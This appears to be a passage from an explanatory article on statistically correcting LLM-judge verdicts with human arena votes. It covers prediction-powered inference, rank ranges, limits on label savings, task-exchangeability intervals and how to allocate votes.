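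Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the judge is, because on average the second term cancels the judge's error in the first.

The interval has to allow for noise in both terms. Suppose the judge and the voter differ on 125 of the 500 battles, with 75 errors in the model's favour and 50 against it. The difference between vote and verdict is then −1 in 75 battles, +1 in 50 and 0 in the rest, so its standard deviation is 0.498 and the standard error of its mean is 0.498/√500, or 0.0222. The mean of the 10,000 verdicts has a standard error of 0.0049. The combined standard error is √(0.0222² + 0.0049²), or 0.0228, which gives a 95% margin of ±4.5 percentage points.

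The 500 votes alone would give ±4.4, so in this case the 10,000 verdicts have made the estimate slightly worse. The remedy is to give the verdicts only partial weight, λ:

corrected win rate = mean vote + λ × (mean verdict on battles without votes − mean verdict on battles with votes).

With λ = 1 this is the first formula, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. It also makes clearer what the judge contributes. The model won 58% of the verdicts on the large set and 57% on the voted set, which suggests that the voted battles happened to be slightly harder for it than usual. The formula therefore raises the voted win rate a little. The best λ in this example is 0.48:

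| Method | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts alone | 58.0% | 57.0–59.0% |
| Votes alone | 52.0% | 47.6–56.4% |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | 53.0% | 48.5–57.5% |
| Weighted correction (λ = 0.48) | 52.5% | 48.7–56.3% |

The verdicts alone give by far the narrowest interval, but it lies entirely outside the interval from the votes. The weighted correction is about as precise as 656 votes would be. Collecting a million verdicts instead of 10,000 would shrink the margin only from ±3.82 to ±3.79 points.

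### What the correction saves

With plentiful verdicts and the best weight, the savings depend only on ρ, the correlation between the verdict and the vote on the same battle:

votes needed with the judge = votes needed without it × (1 − ρ²).

For two evenly matched models and no ties, an unbiased judge that matches a share *a* of votes has a correlation of 2*a* − 1. The last column below applies the formula to a margin of ±10 Arena points, which takes about 4,600 votes without a judge:

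| Correlation | Verdict-level agreement | Votes saved | Votes for ±10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 1% | 4,550 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 9% | 4,190 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 3,450 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 49% | 2,350 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 81% | 870 |

Because the formula squares the correlation, a mediocre judge saves very few votes. The kappas and tie rates in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* imply correlations of roughly 0.07 to 0.38 for its five judges, so the judges would save from less than 1% to about 14% of the votes.

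Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the judge at the top of that range, ordered 34 of 36 pairs of models as voters did. A developer who trusted its averages would have needed no votes, but trusting GPT-6 Luna's would have produced a nearly random order, and the developer can't tell which kind of judge they have without votes. The correction assumes nothing about the judge's averages, so the developer has to check them with votes, and single votes are noisy.

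Where voters are divided, even a judge that always picks the majority's choice would save few votes. Suppose two models are equally popular overall and voters split 65 to 35 on every prompt. The judge's average verdict would be exactly right, but the judge would match only 65% of individual votes, and the correction would reduce the number of votes needed by 9%. Large savings require either voters who mostly agree or some reason to trust the judge's averages.

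### Two tests on arena votes

Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, applied the correction to Bradley–Terry scores. Their paper is not about Arena's later product of the same name. An ordinary fit minimizes the average loss on the votes. The corrected fit minimizes

loss on votes − λ × loss on verdicts for the same battles + λ × loss on verdicts for battles without votes.

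If the voted battles are typical of the rest, the last two terms roughly cancel, and so do the judge's biases. The remainder adjusts for chance differences between the voted sample and the full set.

The researchers took 16,000 arena battles among 20 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to small open models such as Starling 7B, and had GPT-4o mini judge all of them. In each of 250 random splits, they hid most of the votes, estimated the models' scores from the rest, and compared the estimates with the scores from all the votes. With the correction, a given number of votes was as informative as 20% to 25% more votes without it. Across several judges, the gain ranged from 20% to 35%. The corrected 90% intervals contained the full-data score 90% of the time.

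With a gain of 20% to 35%, a margin of ±5 points would require between 13,700 and 15,400 votes instead of 18,500. A model that receives 430 votes a day would reach that margin in 32 to 36 days instead of 43. The gain could be smaller among today's leading models, because judges agree with voters less often when two models are close.

Tuning the weight matters in practice. When Boyeau and colleagues used the same method to compare models that predict how mutations affect a protein, full correction did worse than using the real measurements alone. The tuned version did better, and its weight fell to zero when the automated labels carried no information.

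Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, use the correction to give each model a range of possible ranks. They estimate every model's win rate and how the errors in those estimates are related, then construct a region that should contain all the true win rates at once with 95% probability. For each pair of models, they check whether any point in the region gives both the same win rate. If none does, they rank the model with the higher estimated win rate above the other.

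The settled pairs give each model a best and a worst possible rank. For example, if two of 12 models are settled above a model and seven below it, that model must rank between third and fifth. Whenever the region contains the true win rates, every settled order is correct, so every true rank lies within its range. The 95% guarantee therefore covers the whole ranking, whereas Arena's rank spreads come from separate intervals for each model. The guarantee is approximate, though, and becomes exact only as the number of votes grows very large.

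This guarantee requires many votes. With 12 models, two estimated win rates must be about 4.6 standard errors apart before their order counts as settled. A standard correction for testing all 66 pairs would require about 3.4, so settling the same pair would take only slightly more than half as many votes.

To test the method, the researchers repeatedly drew 6,336 arena battles, 96 for each pair of models, and pretended that only 990 of them had votes. They had no true ranking, so they compared the results with the rank ranges computed from all 6,336 votes. With GPT-4's verdicts alone, the most likely rank differed from the one based on all the votes for 7 of the 12 models, including the top two. After correction with the 990 votes, it differed for 3. GPT-4 alone produced narrower ranges than the corrected method, but they were wrong more often.

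Corrected verdicts from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus also balanced narrow ranges with agreement with the full vote better than the 990 votes alone. Corrected verdicts from GPT-3.5 did not, so a weak judge may not be worth adding. Chatzi and colleagues note that the number of votes needed for reliable win rates grows with the square of the number of models, which may make the method impractical for a long leaderboard.

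### Why a judge rarely saves more than half

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how many labels any such correction can save. Let *b* be the share of items on which a model succeeds, by answering correctly or winning the battle. If the judge's verdict matches the true label at least half the time but no more often than *b*, an unbiased method can save at most half of the labels, however many verdicts it uses. The proof assumes that labels and verdicts are both yes-or-no, that the labelled items are a random sample, and that information about the judge comes only from those items, not from other models or the content of the prompts.

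Suppose, for example, that a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge makes 10 mistakes when grading the answers. The mistakes do the least harm if they are all false alarms, so that the judge flags all 10 wrong answers plus 10 correct ones. The 80 unflagged answers are then all correct, and each of the 20 flagged answers has a 50% chance of being correct. The variance of the labels is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Knowing the judge's flags reduces it to 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, a drop of 44%.

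As the model and the judge both approach perfection, that share rises towards 50% but never reaches it. The full proof shows that no other division of the judge's mistakes between false alarms and missed errors does better. If the new model is right wherever the judge is right, and on some other questions too, the judge can save at most 11% of the labels. But if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, it can make each label worth at most four times as much, rather than twice.

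High agreement does not guarantee that a judge will save human votes either. If a model wins 90% of its battles and a judge picks it at random 90% of the time, the judge matches 82% of votes and has no bias. But it saves no votes, because its verdicts carry no information about which battles the model lost.

The theorem's condition makes most sense for questions with right answers, where the judge may be less accurate than the model. In an arena, *b* is the model's win rate, which depends on its opponents as well as its ability. A frontier model may win only 51% of its battles against other frontier models. A judge that matches 70% of the votes then does not meet the condition, so the theorem sets no limit, even if the judge is a much weaker model. The theorem does apply if a strong model wins 80% of its battles against a weak field and the judge matches 75% of the votes.

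Under the savings formula, a judge comparing evenly matched models has to match more than about 85% of decisive votes to save more than half of them. The better judges in the study of 4,000 arena battles matched about 70%, and disagreement among voters may put 85% out of reach for any judge. Half is therefore still a generous upper limit on the savings for closely matched chat models, although this is because single votes are noisy rather than because of the theorem.

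Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible savings in human labels on real data. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge and the majority of the experts' choices as the true label, the largest gains, seen for some models, nearly doubled the value of a label. That test left out ties and used majorities, which are more predictable than single votes, so savings in an arena should be lower. On the knowledge test MMLU, the value more than doubled only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model.

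When the judge on MMLU gave the probability that an answer was right instead of a yes or no, the savings rose for every model tested. A reward model's fractional votes might offer the same advantage. The researchers say their limit may not apply to tasks with abundant data for training a specialized evaluator, and Arena fits that description well.

### Learning the error from earlier models

An arena also has votes and judge verdicts on the models it has already ranked, which the theorem does not take into account. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) uses these to correct the verdicts on a new model that has no votes.

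The method subtracts each earlier model's automated win rate from its voted one, then sorts these gaps and leaves out the most extreme at both ends. With 99 earlier models, the ends of a 90% interval for the new model's voted win rate are found by adding the fifth-smallest and fifth-largest gaps to its automated win rate. If a judge has usually overrated models by 2 to 4 percentage points, the interval lies about 2 to 4 points below the automated win rate. A 90% interval requires at least 19 earlier models.

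They tested it on 280,737 arena battles among 74 models. Each battle had both a human vote and a verdict from a reward model that Arena had trained. They treated each model in turn as new and checked whether its 90% interval contained the result from its votes:

| Score | Models tested | Verdicts treated as votes | Corrected from other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 73 | 19% | 92% |
| Bradley–Terry score | 30 | about 73% | 93% |

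The middle column shows how misleading an interval is when it covers only sampling noise. The two rows are not directly comparable because the second covers only the newer models. Arena's published description of AutoEval mentions no correction of this kind.

The corrected intervals were also narrow enough to be useful, typically 0.15 wide on the natural-log scale for a Bradley–Terry score, or about ±13 Arena points. By the simple formula, a 90% interval of that width would otherwise take roughly 1,400 to 1,900 votes. For a model with no votes, this reduces the number of votes needed by much more than the ordinary correction does, but an interval this wide would not separate models a few points apart.

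The method needs fewer votes because it assumes that the new model's gap is a random draw from the same pool as the earlier gaps, an assumption Tan and Zrnic call task exchangeability. This is reasonable for an ordinary new model from a familiar company, but doubtful for a model with an unusual style. It is more doubtful still for a model whose developer trained it against the same reward model, since that training tends to raise the automated score more than the voted one. The guarantee is also an average over new models, so the intervals could be wrong for the few unusual models even if they are right for nearly every conventional one.

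A developer with some votes on the new model can combine the two approaches by computing one 95% interval from those votes and another from the earlier gaps, then taking the range where they overlap. If the assumption holds, that range contains the true win rate at least 90% of the time. If the intervals don't overlap, the new model's gap is probably unlike the earlier ones, and it is safer to rely on the votes.

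### Where to spend the votes first

Some of the human votes should come from a random sample of the battles that the judge scores. A judge's error on ordinary arena prompts is a poor guide to its error on Arena-Hard's difficult ones. To show the problem, Boyeau and colleagues chose labelled images that favoured one category in an image-recognition test. Their nominal 90% intervals contained the true accuracy only 50% of the time with 50 labels. With 500 labels the figure fell to 16%, because the intervals had narrowed around the wrong value. Giving more weight to labels for under-represented kinds of image raised the figure above 90%.

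A developer can therefore deliberately choose some battles for voting more often than others, as long as they know the probability of choosing each one. If a group makes up 30% of battles but gets 45% of the votes, each of its votes should count for 0.30/0.45, or two thirds of a vote.

New model families should get human votes early, because the judge's past errors are least reliable for predicting its errors on them. A few hundred votes can reveal a large bias. In the example at the start of this section, 500 votes measured the judge's average error to within 4.4 percentage points, enough to detect the double-digit biases that some judges have for or against a company's models. Measuring the error to within 1 point, or about 7 Arena points, would take about 9,500 votes. A routine update to a familiar model can start with fewer votes.

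Among familiar models, the developer should spend votes on close pairs before distant ones, since a good proxy usually orders the distant ones correctly. Detecting a 10-point gap takes about 9,400 direct battles, or 7,100 with a judge whose correlation with votes is 0.5. Detecting a 2-point gap with the same judge would take about 177,000 battles. Unless a decision depends on a gap that small, the developer would do better to call the models tied and spend the votes on pairs 10 to 20 points apart.

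Concentrating votes on battles where two judges disagree helps much only if votes on the other battles are predictable. Suppose two judges agree on 70% of battles, and voters are evenly split on the rest. If voters side with the judges in 75% of the battles where they agree, those votes are nearly as uncertain as the others, and the best allocation saves less than 1% of the votes a random sample would need. If voters side with them 95% of the time, it saves about 15%. Arena votes are probably closer to the first case, so choosing individual battles this way gains little when the aim is to estimate a win rate.

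Disagreement between judges is a better guide to which models to compare. If one judge puts model A 30 points ahead of model B and another puts it 30 points behind, at least one has the order wrong. If the true gap is 30 points in either direction, about 1,000 direct battles between the two models should be enough to show which judge is wrong.
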